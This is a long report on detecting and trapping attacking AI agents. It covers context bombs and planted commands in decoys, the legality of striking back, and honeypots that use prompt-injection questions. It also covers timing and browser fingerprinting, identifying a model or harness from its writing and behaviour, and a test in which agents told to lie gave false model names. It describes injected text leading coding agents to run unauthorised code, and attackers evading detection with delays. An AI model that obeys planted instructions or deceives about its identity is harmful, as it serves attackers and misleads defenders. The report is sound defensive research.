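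Mantis selected its wording at random from a prepared pool to make filtering harder. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese acknowledged that attackers could still learn to filter out the planted instructions or avoid the decoys, but argued that this would often require a person to supervise the agent, making attacks slower and harder to scale. A filter written once and shared would need much less supervision, so the argument is stronger for new traps than for published ones.

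### Harm to legitimate agents

A context bomb can affect the defender's own agents as well as an intruder's. Tracebit found its candidates by testing them on agents that were doing routine administration, so they can stop legitimate work. An agent investigating a breach would be at particular risk, because it might open the same secrets as the intruder and stop when the company most needed it.

Cox suggests using bombs aimed at models that the company doesn't run itself. A company that uses only Claude, for example, could plant texts aimed at Chinese models. This would leave it open to attackers who also use Claude, which was the strongest attacker in the clean runs. He also suggests placing bombs where only an agent reading every secret would find them, since an agent fixing a particular fault is more likely to fetch only the secret it needs. There are no figures for either measure, because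 the test had no legitimate agents working in the full AWS account.

Planted commands are more dangerous than planted refusals. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which researchers planted text that led Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to run unauthorised code while searching software for vulnerabilities. The models included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so recent models can still obey planted commands in some settings. A defender who plants a command for intruders could accidentally compromise a colleague's security agent, or one belonging to a firm hired to test the network.

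Planted text can also spread beyond the decoy, because software often copies error messages and file contents into logs, backups and search indexes, where other agents may read them. Mantis sends its text only after a break-in, so fewer agents receive it directly, but this doesn't stop the copies from spreading. A defender can keep decoy output out of shared logs and test how the company's own agents respond to the planted text.

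People may also find the planted text. A mention of biological weapons in a company's password store could alarm an employee or set off an investigation. Encoding the text makes people less likely to read it by accident, and a private record of where it is planted would let the security team explain any that is found.

### The legal problem of striking back

In many countries, it is a crime to break into someone else's computer, even one that has attacked yours. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access, and neither has traditionally given victims a general right to hack back. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese acknowledged legal and ethical concerns about Mantis's strike-back mode and kept their experiments to isolated machines and practice targets. Pasquini and colleagues later wrote that such methods are not generally applicable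 because they can count as hacking back.

A defender would take a serious legal risk by relying on the argument that the attacker's own agent ran the command, so nobody broke in. The defender wrote the command to gain access, and the machine's owner never agreed to it.

A counterattack could hit a machine that does not belong to the attacker. Intruders often work through computers and cloud accounts they have taken over, so the counterattack could damage another victim's system or expose that victim's data. A careful attacker might also run the agent in an isolated environment, as both Heckel and the Mantis researchers recognised. The defender would then take the legal risk and gain little.

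Text that stalls an agent or makes it refuse carries less legal risk, because it doesn't give the defender access to anyone's machine. AgentTrap's attempt to obtain an API key from the attacker's machine falls in between. Receiving the key may already raise legal questions, and using it to enter the attacker's account would raise the same questions as Mantis's counterattack. Heckel imagined the authorities, not the victim, using the access that his fake exploit opened. A company can help the authorities without entering the attacker's machine, by keeping the decoy's records and handing them over.

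## Telling an AI agent from a person or a script

A context bomb does nothing to an ordinary script, and a person who finds one can ignore it. Defenders therefore need to know what kind of intruder they are facing, as does anyone measuring how often AI agents attack. A single command rarely identifies the intruder, because a person, a script or an agent could have sent it. The timing of the commands and how each one follows from the system's last reply usually provide more evidence.

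### What the target can see

An agent needs time between commands because the model has to read each reply before it writes the next tool call. At 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, a model would take half a second to write a 50-token command, but over ten seconds if it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning first. The model can also put several commands in one tool call, so the target receives a quick burst, followed by a pause while the model reads the results.

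The security vendor LimaCharlie says human intruders type unevenly and stop to think, while scripts run fixed sequences at perfectly regular intervals. The table lists rough tendencies, all of which have exceptions.

| Signal | Person | Simple script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between commands | Several seconds or more, uneven | Very short or very regular | About a second, or much longer if the model reasons first |
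| Bursts and pauses | Long pauses to read and think | Few | Bursts from one tool call, then a pause |
| Changes of tool | Occasional | Only those its author planned | Often several in one session |
| Reaction to an error | Tries something else after reading it | Repeats, skips or stops | Often sends a corrected command within seconds |
| Use of information that requires reading | Yes, slowly | Only if its author expected it | Yes, often quickly |

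An experiment summarised by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, shows several of these signals together. A web honeypot received 58 requests in 19 minutes through one exit point of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The visitor switched between command-line tools, Python and a browser identity, changed strategy partway through, and used fake credentials hidden in the page's source code. The requests came in bursts but averaged one every 20 seconds, which a person could manage. The use of the fake credentials is better evidence against a simple script, since the visitor had to notice them and understand what they were for. But a person could have done the same, and the requests may have come from more than one visitor, since many people can share a Tor exit point.

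Agents that post text leave other clues. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers searched for odd names agents gave themselves and phrases they reused, and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds consisted of only a few posts, and much of the activity has not been independently confirmed.

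### Palisade's SSH honeypot

In October 2024, the AI safety group Palisade Research put a decoy SSH server online to look for AI agents among ordinary attackers (Reworr and Volkov, 2025, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). The group built it from Cowrie, an open-source honeypot, and spread it over ten network addresses in several countries. They gave it tempting domain names, such as gov-defense-dev.il, and made sure it appeared in search engines that hackers use to find machines.

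The test has four steps.

1. The intruder connects and encounters planted text in the login banner, in the output of common commands, or in a file.
2. The text asks for something that a simple script wouldn't do. One version mentioned a secret command, "cat8193", whose key was the name of the first US president. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* gives another question: "What sound do cats make?"
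3. If the intruder responds correctly, the honeypot asks for a poem about its original purpose and goals, to try to draw out the operator's instructions. Reworr and Volkov left this until second because their test agents were more willing to run an odd command than to reveal their instructions.
4. The researchers compare the intruder's response times with a threshold of 1.7 seconds. Palisade counts an intruder that passes the planted test as a "potential" AI agent, and one that also responds quickly enough as "confirmed".

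The questions separate language models from simple scripts, but a person can answer them too, perhaps while pretending to be a model. The timing check is meant to exclude people.

Reworr and Volkov set the threshold by running their own agents, based on GPT-4o, against the honeypot before it went online. The agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, even when responding to planted text, while human testers needed several seconds to read, think and type. The researchers don't report how many people they timed, or how often a person replied faster than the threshold or an agent replied slower, so the test's error rates are unknown.

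Two sessions show how much the classification depends on the response-time threshold. In one, the intruder obeyed the first request and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, right at the limit. In the other, the intruder also obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this second intruder was probably a person but possibly a slow agent. It could also have been a person copying text between the server and a chatbot.

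### Fourteen potential agents

By January 2025, Palisade Research's honeypot had recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. Dropzone AI, a security vendor, later quoted 12.4 million interactions, nine potential agents and three confirmed. A December 2025 copy of the honeypot's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and still three confirmed. These totals predate the ARTEX campaigns of 2026.

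The figure of 14 potential agents counts attempts, which came from seven addresses. Three addresses made ten of the attempts, and two of those three differ only in their last digit, so a single person or agent may have made several of them. None of the ten passed the timing check. All three confirmed attempts came from addresses that appeared once.

### Why timing can't stand alone

Suppose a timing test catches every AI agent and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Over 16,629,593 interactions, it would produce about 16,600 false alarms. If the 14 potential agents were all real and there were no others, about one alarm in 1,200 would be correct.

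The general formula for the share of alarms that are correct is:

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of interactions that come from agents), s is the share of agents the test catches, and f is the share of other interactions it wrongly flags. When b is tiny, even a small f produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If agents made 1% of the interactions, about 91% of the same test's flags would be correct. A test that was useless in 2025 could therefore become useful as AI attacks become common, even if the test doesn't improve.

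The false-alarm rate for Palisade's threshold is also far higher than 0.1%. Reworr and Volkov found that most of the bots attacking the honeypot responded in under 1.7 seconds as well. If more than half of all interactions were that fast, timing alone would flag over eight million of them.

The planted questions reduce 16.6 million interactions to 14, so timing has to separate agents from people only among those 14. The result still depends on how often people respond quickly. If all 14 were separate people and each had a 10% chance of passing the timing check, three or more would pass about 16% of the time. With a 1% chance each, that falls to about 0.03%. Palisade could make its "confirmed" label much more convincing by publishing response times for a large group of people.

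### Why the confirmed count doesn't measure AI attacks

The ratio of three to 16.6 million, or one in 5.5 million, is a poor measure of how common AI agents are, because the 16.6 million counts attempts rather than attackers. One script guessing passwords can add thousands of attempts, while an agent may add only a few. The ten busiest addresses made about 808,000 attempts, or 5% of the total.

The three confirmed cases also leave out any agent that missed the planted text, ignored it or answered too slowly. Palisade based the planted text on an "important message" attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. Pasquini and colleagues tested an injection from the same benchmark, and newer agents recognised it in every usable run, so Palisade's test may miss more agents now than it did in 2024.

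Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their honeypot captures only a narrow range of attacks. It offers an SSH login at ten addresses, whereas the 2026 attacks described earlier targeted Langflow and n8n servers, Microsoft 365 accounts and credentials for AI models. The count leaves out any agent that never tries SSH.

The count may also overstate the number of real attacks. Palisade has publicised the project, so someone could send an agent to the honeypot out of curiosity, and that visit might pass both tests. The three confirmed cases are reasonable evidence that agents had reached public servers by 2025, but not a reliable minimum for the number of malicious ones.

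### Agents that use a web browser

A website can collect more information about its visitors than an SSH server can, because browsers reveal a lot about the machines they run on. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test websites, sent six AI web agents and older automation tools to them, and also visited the sites themselves. They then trained a classifier that used three kinds of information to identify the tool behind each visit or recognise a person.

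The first was the visitor's network address and provider. The second was a fingerprint of TLS, the system that encrypts web traffic. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and the list varies between programs. The third was information that code on the page can read from the browser, such as screen size, number of processor cores and permission settings.

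| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network address and provider | 59.6% |
| TLS fingerprint | 45.4% |
| Network address, provider and TLS fingerprint | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All three kinds | 99.3% |

Agents running in the cloud were the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 and 13 processor cores. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to recognise because they shared that user's network address and often had the same TLS fingerprint as an ordinary browser.

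Attempts to hide sometimes made an agent more obvious. In stealth mode, Crawl4AI, an open-source agent, reported a notification permission value that doesn't exist in a normal browser. Browser Use, another agent, made 98% of its stealth visits from data-centre addresses, compared with 2% in its ordinary cloud mode. But existing defences didn't necessarily stop a recognisable agent. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence tested, including CAPTCHAs.

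The 99.3% accuracy probably overstates how well the classifier would work on a public website. All the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux machines. The test visits were a random fifth of the same dataset, so the same tools and machines also appeared in the training data. The accuracy also counts mistaking one agent for another as an error, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would flag real people.

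*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI agents with 56 students who used their own computers. Both groups booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved continuously across the page. Browser Use, one of the agents, averaged about five milliseconds between keystrokes, far less than any student.

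A classifier using only typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour achieved an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. On a task left out of its training, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised it to at least 0.93. A defender who uses behaviour to spot agents would therefore need training examples from pages like the ones they protect.

These methods may not help much against an attacking agent that never opens a browser. Fayolle and colleagues left simple web-request tools out of their classifier because such tools don't run the code that collects browser details. When OpenClaw fetched pages through a Python library, it had the same TLS fingerprint as cURL, a common command-line tool. Such a fingerprint can identify the program that sent a request, but not whether a model or a script was controlling that program.

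### Delays and faster models

An attacker can hide an agent's speed by making the harness wait before each command. An average wait of ten seconds would add about 17 minutes to a 100-command attack. The attacker could still reach as many targets by running more sessions at once, though each target's defender would have longer to respond. On Palisade's honeypot, a delayed agent that answered the questions would still count as a potential agent, but no longer as a confirmed one.

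Random delays don't remove every clue to which model is behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) added such delays to browsing agents to test a classifier that identifies the model. The delays badly weakened the classifier, but it largely recovered after retraining on delayed sessions, because it relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked. The study included no human visitors, so it doesn't show that a defender could still tell a delayed agent from a person.

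Timing thresholds also go out of date as models change, even if attackers do nothing to evade them. Palisade chose its 1.7-second threshold using agents based on GPT-4o. A newer model that reasons at length before each command could exceed the threshold and look like a person. A much faster model would stay under it, but its timing would be harder to tell from a script's, so the defender would have to rely on the planted questions to separate the two. A defender could repeat the timing tests with each major model, including slow reasoning settings, but the response times of slow agents and people would still overlap.

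Other habits that give agents away can change with an instruction, even when the model stays the same. In the forum task, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria told the agents to type using keystrokes instead of pasting. Only Claude for Chrome switched, and it typed with less than a millisecond between keys, so it still didn't look human. Software updates can also change these habits, as Fayolle and colleagues saw when several tools changed noticeably during their four-month study.

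### Mixed attacks and scripts written by a model

Many intrusions don't fit into one category. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a "hybrid tempo" that occurs when a person gives an AI system a command and waits for the results before giving another. The target might see quick bursts of activity separated by long gaps. An average over the whole session would hide this pattern, so a defender should examine each stretch separately. CrowdStrike saw a human operator steering ARTEX agents at key decisions, which could plausibly produce this pattern.

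A model can also write a script before the attack and take no further part. The defender then sees only the script's fixed order and machine-like timing. The sorted, evenly spaced sign-ins that Huntress attributed to a script are equally consistent with one written by a model or by a person. The distinction hardly matters to a defender choosing traps, because neither kind of script can read a planted file and change what it does next.

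An agent may switch between the two modes within a single attack. It could read an error message, write a short program to try thousands of addresses, run it, and read the results. The 31,409 requests that ARTEX sent in one Gingerbread House test may have come from such a program. A defender who looked only at a burst of requests like this would mistake the agent for a script. The commands just before and after the burst are more likely to reveal the agent.

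A script can also be programmed with the answers to published questions. Reworr and Volkov printed "cat8193" and its key in their paper, so anyone could add them to an ordinary bot. Defenders can make this harder by changing the questions or hiding the test in a routine task. Pasquini and colleagues suggest a service that requires a written change record before it releases credentials. A simple script would be unlikely to produce a suitable record, but one that sends the request to an LLM could.

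Correctly identifying a visitor as an AI agent doesn't show that it is hostile. The security firm Sophos found that a browsing add-on for Claude Code set off a rule meant to catch credential theft, because the add-on decrypted sensitive browser data. Any contact with a honeypot is suspicious, so mislabeling a visitor there mostly makes the statistics less accurate. But if a live system allows customers' or employees' agents, the defender needs separate evidence of an attack before blocking one.

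## Identifying the model and the harness

Once a defender has worked out that an intruder is an AI agent, they can try to identify its model and harness, which helps them choose a trap. Tracebit's context bombs, for instance, needed different topics for Chinese and Western models, and a decoy key is useless against Hermes Agent if the harness masks it before the model reads it. Identification can also help link attacks. If three break-ins come from the same unusual pairing of model and harness, the defender has a reason to look for other signs of a common operator.

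### What the defender can observe

Identifying a model is fairly easy for someone who can query it. The tool LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) sends eight queries to an application and identifies the model from the answers. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, it distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tells an agent to copy ambiguous strings into a tool call, then identifies the model from how it repairs the resulting errors.

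A defender under attack can't use these methods, because the intruder's model takes its instructions from someone else. Pasquini and colleagues call this position "blind and passive". The defender is blind because they see only the requests and commands that reach the target, not the model's messages, reasoning or tool calls, and passive because they can't query the model.

The defender controls the target and can decide what a visitor must supply to get further. Pasquini and colleagues built their system, Shibboleth, around this control. Its name comes from a biblical story in which people revealed their origin by how they pronounced the word.

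### Discriminative power

Some interactions reveal much more than others. Almost every agent loads a web server's front page in the same way, but two agents that have to invent a job title will probably invent different ones. Pasquini and colleagues call the difference an interaction's discriminative power, δ. For an interaction g and attackers with different configurations (pairings of model and harness) c and c′, it is:

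δ(g) = average over all pairs c ≠ c′ of TV(P_c, P_c′)

P_c is the probability distribution of the inputs that configuration c supplies. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each input. It is 0 if two configurations supply the same inputs equally often and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

Suppose that a decoy login form receives usernames from three configurations, with these probabilities:

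| Username | Configuration A | Configuration B | Configuration C |
|---|---|---|---|
| admin | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| root | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| test | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The distance between A and B is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. It is also 0.4 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. The form's discriminative power is the average of the three, about 0.27. If the defender knew that the attacker was either A or B, with equal probability, the best guess from one username would be right 70% of the time. The average doesn't show that the username is no help in telling A from C.

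Nobody can calculate δ exactly for a realistic interaction, because the true distributions are unknown and a free-text field allows practically endless inputs. In their design loop, Pasquini and colleagues instead measured how well an LLM judge sorted the attack records.

### Requiring a model name

The most direct method is to make the agent state its model. The Shibboleth trap from the comparison with injections is an MCP server that appears to hold deployment keys for electrical substations. It uses sampling, an optional MCP feature that lets a server ask the client's model to generate text. The trap makes sampling compulsory and requires the client to name the model it will use, so the request for the model's name looks like a technical requirement. In one run, Mistral Medium 3.5 sent an empty opening message, received an error that described the missing field, and sent its real name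 two seconds later. It also called its client "openclaw-agent", which revealed the harness.

Agents often give the names of retired models, so the trap requires a provider and a model in a fixed format and rejects names on a list of known false answers. The researchers take the first valid name as the answer. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given, valid or not. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six retired names, which the trap rejected, before giving its own.

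A name can identify a model that the defender has never tested. But the defender must keep updating the list of refused names, because agents will falsely give different names as today's models retire. The list would also make the trap refuse a truthful answer from an agent running on an old model.

### Recognising a model's writing

After the agent gives a name, the MCP trap demands text. Before it releases the keys, the client has to write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note, which explains how to undo a change. Models differ in the wording, order and detail of such documents, and a simple classifier can use those differences:

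1. It cuts each text into overlapping sequences of two to five characters within words. "Rollback" gives "ro", "rol", "roll" and so on.
2. It gives each sequence a weight, which is higher if the sequence is common in this text and rare in the others.
3. It averages the weights over all the texts from one attack, which produces a fingerprint for that attack.
4. It compares the fingerprint with a stored average for each known model and picks the closest match. The measure is cosine similarity, which is high when two fingerprints have their large and small weights in the same places.

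The defender can add a new model without retraining the classifier by running a few test attacks with that model and storing the average. Pasquini and colleagues also tried more complex methods, including one that represents the meaning of whole sentences, but these did no better on familiar models and worse on new ones.

Asking an agent for more text doesn't always produce more evidence. An earlier version of the trap asked for five documents per substation. Kimi K3 completed the set for one substation, then sent the same log entry and commit message for a second, changing only the site name.

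### Accuracy across 15 models

Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models on the MCP trap and two other traps. One was a fake change-approval desk that used A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, and also required written documents. The other was an SSH server that asked for a name but no writing. When a trap collected both a declared name and writing, the researchers used the name if it was valid and the writing if it wasn't.

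The writing classifier was tested in three ways. In the easiest test, its training data included attacks with the same models, harnesses and tasks. The other two tests used a task or a harness that was left out of the training data.

| Trap | Evidence | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar task | Unfamiliar harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Name alone | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| MCP | Writing alone | 45% | 36% | 41% |
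| MCP | Both | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| A2A | Name alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A2A | Writing alone | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| A2A | Both | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| SSH | Name alone | 84% | 84% | 84% |

A random guess among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing does contain information about the model. But guesses based on the writing were wrong in roughly half of the runs or more. Adding the writing to the name the agent declared raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points, to between 90% and 92%. That accuracy therefore mostly reflects how often agents without instructions to lie name their model truthfully.

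The writing is more useful if the defender can accept a shortlist. The right model was among the classifier's top three in 54% to 78% of runs, depending on the trap and test. A defender could then choose bait that has worked on all three models.

Accuracy also varied by model. With both kinds of evidence, the researchers identified Grok 4.6 in every run and Hy3 in 79% of runs. GLM-5.3 usually gave its real name, but the classifier recognised it from its writing only 21% of the time. A defender's accuracy in practice would depend on which models attackers use.

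Timing limits how useful identification is for choosing a trap. Shibboleth analyses the records offline, so the result would usually help with the next attack. To switch traps during an attack, a defender would have to run the classifier live and get an answer before the agent left.

### Probing the harness

The harness had little visible effect on what the models wrote, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for technical differences in how harnesses run commands. They built a fourth trap, a fake controller for software updates, to tell apart Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code without asking the agent to identify itself.

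The first probe uses secret masking to identify the harness. The controller's log leaks three credentials. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw each mask a different pair of them before the model reads the log, while OpenCode and Claude Code mask none.

| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shown | Masked | Shown | Shown |
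| Two-part token | Masked | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Three-part token | Masked | Masked | Shown | Shown |

Any of the three lets the agent continue, and every harness shows at least one in full. If the agent logs in with the complete three-part token, its harness must be OpenCode or Claude Code. If it sends a token with the middle missing, the characters that mark the gap can reveal the harness. Hermes Agent writes three full stops, and OpenClaw writes a single ellipsis character.

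The second probe tests the harness's time limits. When the agent requests a retry of a failed update, the controller waits 150 seconds before it responds. Some harnesses kill a command that takes too long, which closes the connection to the trap. Others leave the command running and return control to the model, so a new request arrives while the old one is still open. The trap can also send a log one line every 45 seconds, which distinguishes harnesses that stop a command after a period without output from those that stop it after a fixed total time.

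The third probe tests for parallel calls. The controller instructs the agent to check each failed machine before a retry, and each check takes a second or two. If several checks overlap, the harness probably runs tool calls at the same time. If they arrive one after another, the harness may run them in sequence, or the model may have issued only one at a time.

For each result, the researchers list the harnesses that could have produced it, then keep those that appear on every list. If the model could have caused a result instead of the harness, they treat it as a hint rather than proof. They wrote the rules before the test, using the source code of about 20 harnesses, so they can sometimes identify a harness that has never attacked the trap.

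The method identified the correct harness in 92% of runs. Firm evidence was available in 44% of runs and was always correct. Another 47% depended on hints. Three of the six errors came from misleading hints and three from sessions too short to give a result. The published percentages are consistent with 66 correct answers in 72 runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 83% to 96%. Asking the agent to name its harness was slightly less accurate, at 85% on the A2A trap and 81% on the SSH trap.

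All the Claude Code runs used Claude Opus 5, and Opus 5 ran in no other harness. Some of the hints for Claude Code could therefore come from the model rather than the harness. The rules also depend on details such as default time limits, which a harness update can change.

### When the agent gives a false name

An attacker can defeat a request for the model's name by telling the agent to lie. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the A2A trap with six models and one task. They told the agents never to reveal the model's identity and to give one of three false names when asked. The agents gave a false name in 92% of runs and their real one in the other 8%.

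| Evidence | No instruction to lie | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 95% | 8% |
| Writing alone | 81% | 77% |
| Both, original rule | 100% | 8% |
| Both, repaired rule | 100% | 79% |

The original rule failed because it accepted any valid name and did not use the writing. The repaired rule accepts a name only if the defender has a stored fingerprint for that model, and otherwise uses the writing. Its 79% accuracy comes from the 8% of runs with a true name, plus 77% of the remaining 92%.

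The repair worked because all three false names belonged to real models outside the group of 15 that the researchers had fingerprinted. If an attacker told the agent to call itself Kimi K3 or Grok 4.6, which are in the group, the repaired rule would accept the name, and accuracy would presumably fall back to about 8%.

Unless lying were common, most mismatches between the model an agent names and the model its writing points to would come from truthful agents. In the main tests, the writing pointed to the wrong model in about half of the runs, even though nobody had told the agents to lie. A defender who treated a mismatch as a sign of lying would therefore mostly flag truthful agents.

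The 81% and 77% for writing are much higher than the 54% on the same trap in the main test. The concealment test used fewer models, one task and a single harness per model, and the stored fingerprints already covered every model, harness and task involved. It is good evidence that a false name barely changes how a model writes, but a poor guide to accuracy on agents the fingerprints don't cover. The instruction also didn't tell the agents to disguise their style.

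### Shell commands and browser actions

A defender can also identify a model from its ordinary activity, without asking the agent for a name or any writing. *Trace* (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026) identifies a penetration-testing agent's model family from the shell commands it runs on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace identified the right family in 98% of sessions, from among seven models. However, each family had only one model, all the sessions came from one hacking-challenge scenario, and the test data resembled the training data. Trace also doesn't identify the harness. If it stayed as accurate in more varied attacks, it would suit SSH honeypots well, since they already record every command.

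Lugoloobi and colleagues ran 14 models as browser agents in the same harness and had them answer questions on Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing. A classifier used 41 measures from these records, such as the average gap between clicks.

The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the models, ranged from 73% to 79% across four sets of tasks. The 96% in the paper's abstract is the score for one model, Seed 2.0 Lite, on one of the sets. The average score rose from 27% after 10 recorded events to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, so an agent that made a quick visit would often escape identification.

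These fingerprints became unreliable when the harness or task changed. A classifier trained in one harness did little better than chance in another, though training on both restored the score to between 74% and 81%. Changing the task could lower the score just as much. The classifier's score for identifying Qwen3.5-27B on one set of Wikipedia questions was 97% when it had trained on that set and 2% when it had trained on the other.

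The writing classifier in Shibboleth lost at most four percentage points on an unfamiliar harness. One likely reason is that prose reaches the target largely as the model wrote it, whereas a browser harness controls what the model sees of a page and how its decisions become clicks. Of the two browser harnesses, one gave the model only screenshots, while the other also gave it the page's text.

A high score can also come from the harness alone. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (*Whose Agent Are You?*, 2026) distinguished six web agents from one another, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. Their classifier used network details and behaviour on a test website, which included a button that appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel. Three of the six agents, AutoGen, Skyvern and Browser Use, ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The classifier must have told those three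 apart by their harnesses, and the study is not evidence that it could identify a model. The seven browsing agents that Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested were also products with their own harnesses.

### Why the percentages aren't comparable

| Study | What it identifies | Evidence | Number of candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Model version | Declared name and writing | 15 | 90% to 92% accuracy |
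| Pasquini and colleagues | Harness | Masking, time limits and parallel calls | 4 | 92% accuracy |
| Ediga and Chattopadhyay | Model family | Shell commands | 7 | 98% accuracy |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Model version | Browser actions and timing | 14 | 73% to 79% average F1 |
| Kang and colleagues | Web agent | Network details and browser behaviour | 6, plus people and crawlers | 100% accuracy |

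Trace's 98% doesn't show that shell commands identify a model better than the model's writing does. Trace had seven candidate models, each from a different family, while Shibboleth had 15, including close relatives such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash. Trace also covered only one scenario, while Shibboleth covered seven kinds of attack task.

Shibboleth's figure also depends on the agents' cooperation, and would fall sharply if attackers routinely told their agents to lie. A false name would not affect a classifier that used only shell commands or clicks. A fair comparison would run the same models, harnesses and tasks against all the methods and score the results in the same way, but nobody has published one.

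### Unknown and modified models

In these tests, the classifier mostly chooses from models it already knows. A real attacker may use a newly released model. Shibboleth's writing classifier always returns the closest stored match, so it would misidentify the new model as one of the stored ones.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could detect an unfamiliar model. They left one model at a time out of the training data and measured how well the classifier separated it from the known ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6. GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks, but Seed 2.0 Lite scored 0.38 on another, even though it had been among the easiest models to identify when it was in the training data. Good performance on known models therefore does not guarantee that a classifier will detect an unfamiliar one.

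A declared name can fill this gap if the agent is truthful, as when one of the Shibboleth traps on the internet caught DeepSeek-V4.1, a model that Shibboleth's designers had never tested. But the repaired rule would have rejected that name because it had no matching fingerprint, and would have labelled the attacker as one of the known models. Without a fingerprint, the rule can't distinguish a true name from a false one. A defender could avoid the problem by recording the claimed name and the closest fingerprint separately, for example "claims to be DeepSeek-V4.1, writes most like DeepSeek V4 Pro".

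Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model, raises a different difficulty because it can change the model's style, choice of commands or refusals while leaving much else alone. The models Lugoloobi and colleagues tested included one fine-tuned model, UI-TARS-1.5, which its developers made from Qwen2.5-VL. The classifier identified it well, with scores of 83% to 92%, but Qwen2.5-VL wasn't among the models tested, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier could tell a modified model from its parent.

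Matching a modified model to its parent may be enough to choose a trap, or it may badly mislead the defender. Bait designed for the parent should still work if the modified model still tries every password it finds. But if the attacker has removed the model's refusals, a context bomb may fail even though the model's writing still resembles the parent's. The defender needs to know whether the model still has the specific behavior the trap relies on, and a fingerprint based on a different trait can't establish that.

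An attacker may also use several models. ARTEX can switch providers during an attack, and Shibboleth averages all the writing from one attack into a single fingerprint. If two models wrote the documents, the average might resemble neither, or might even resemble a third model. Classifying each document separately would make a switch easier to notice, but each result would rest on less evidence.

### A model's identity is not the attacker's

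Even perfectly identifying the model and harness would not reveal who was behind the attack. Anyone can obtain DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, so identifying them wouldn't have led Unit 42 to an attacker in Zhuhai. Microsoft has linked ARTEX to six groups, and two attacks that use it may have nothing else in common.

Unrelated attacks will often use the same popular tools. If half of all attacks used one model, at least a quarter of unrelated pairs of attacks would have a model in common. A rare harness, a privately modified model or a distinctive instruction that appeared in both attacks would be stronger evidence of a link. Even a false name could help link attacks if an operator told every agent to give the same unusual one. Attacks that use different models may still come from the same operator, who can change models between attacks or run several at once.

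Investigators have traditionally linked attacks partly by technique, on the assumption that groups have lasting preferences. AI agents also weaken that evidence. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), agents imitated known hacking groups, including APT28 and APT29, which Western governments tie to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese group APT41. In runs where the agents got deep into the network, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used matched the official profile of the group they were imitating. In a second scenario, where they made less progress, they used few of the expected techniques.

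The same experiments suggest that agents can also choose the same technique because of the target. In eight of ten runs on a simulated company network, the attackers took over Velociraptor, a tool for managing the company's computers, using credentials already configured there. An investigator who saw that technique in several real attacks might wrongly infer a common operator when similar agents had found the same easy route. To identify the operator, investigators need evidence of the operator's own actions, such as servers they rented, payment accounts they used or files they exposed by mistake.

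## Whether a trap that catches one copy catches the others

An attacker can start 50 copies of a model almost as easily as one. The copies have the same weights, so a defender might expect a trap that catches one of them to catch the rest. A trap transfers if it also works on agents other than the one the defender tested. Those agents may differ from the tested one in four ways:

- **New samples.** The weights, instructions and harness are the same, and only the random choices differ.
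- **A new prompt or harness.** The weights are the same, but the operator has changed the instructions or the surrounding software.
- **A new version.** The developer has released a successor, or someone has fine-tuned the model.
- **A different model.** Another developer trained it, perhaps on much of the same public text.

### Fifty copies and one trap

Suppose 50 copies each encounter a piece of bait that a copy touches 20% of the time. If the copies choose independently, the chance that none of them touches it is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, so the defender is almost certain to get an alert. If they all make the same choice, the chance of an alert is 20%, the same as for a single copy.

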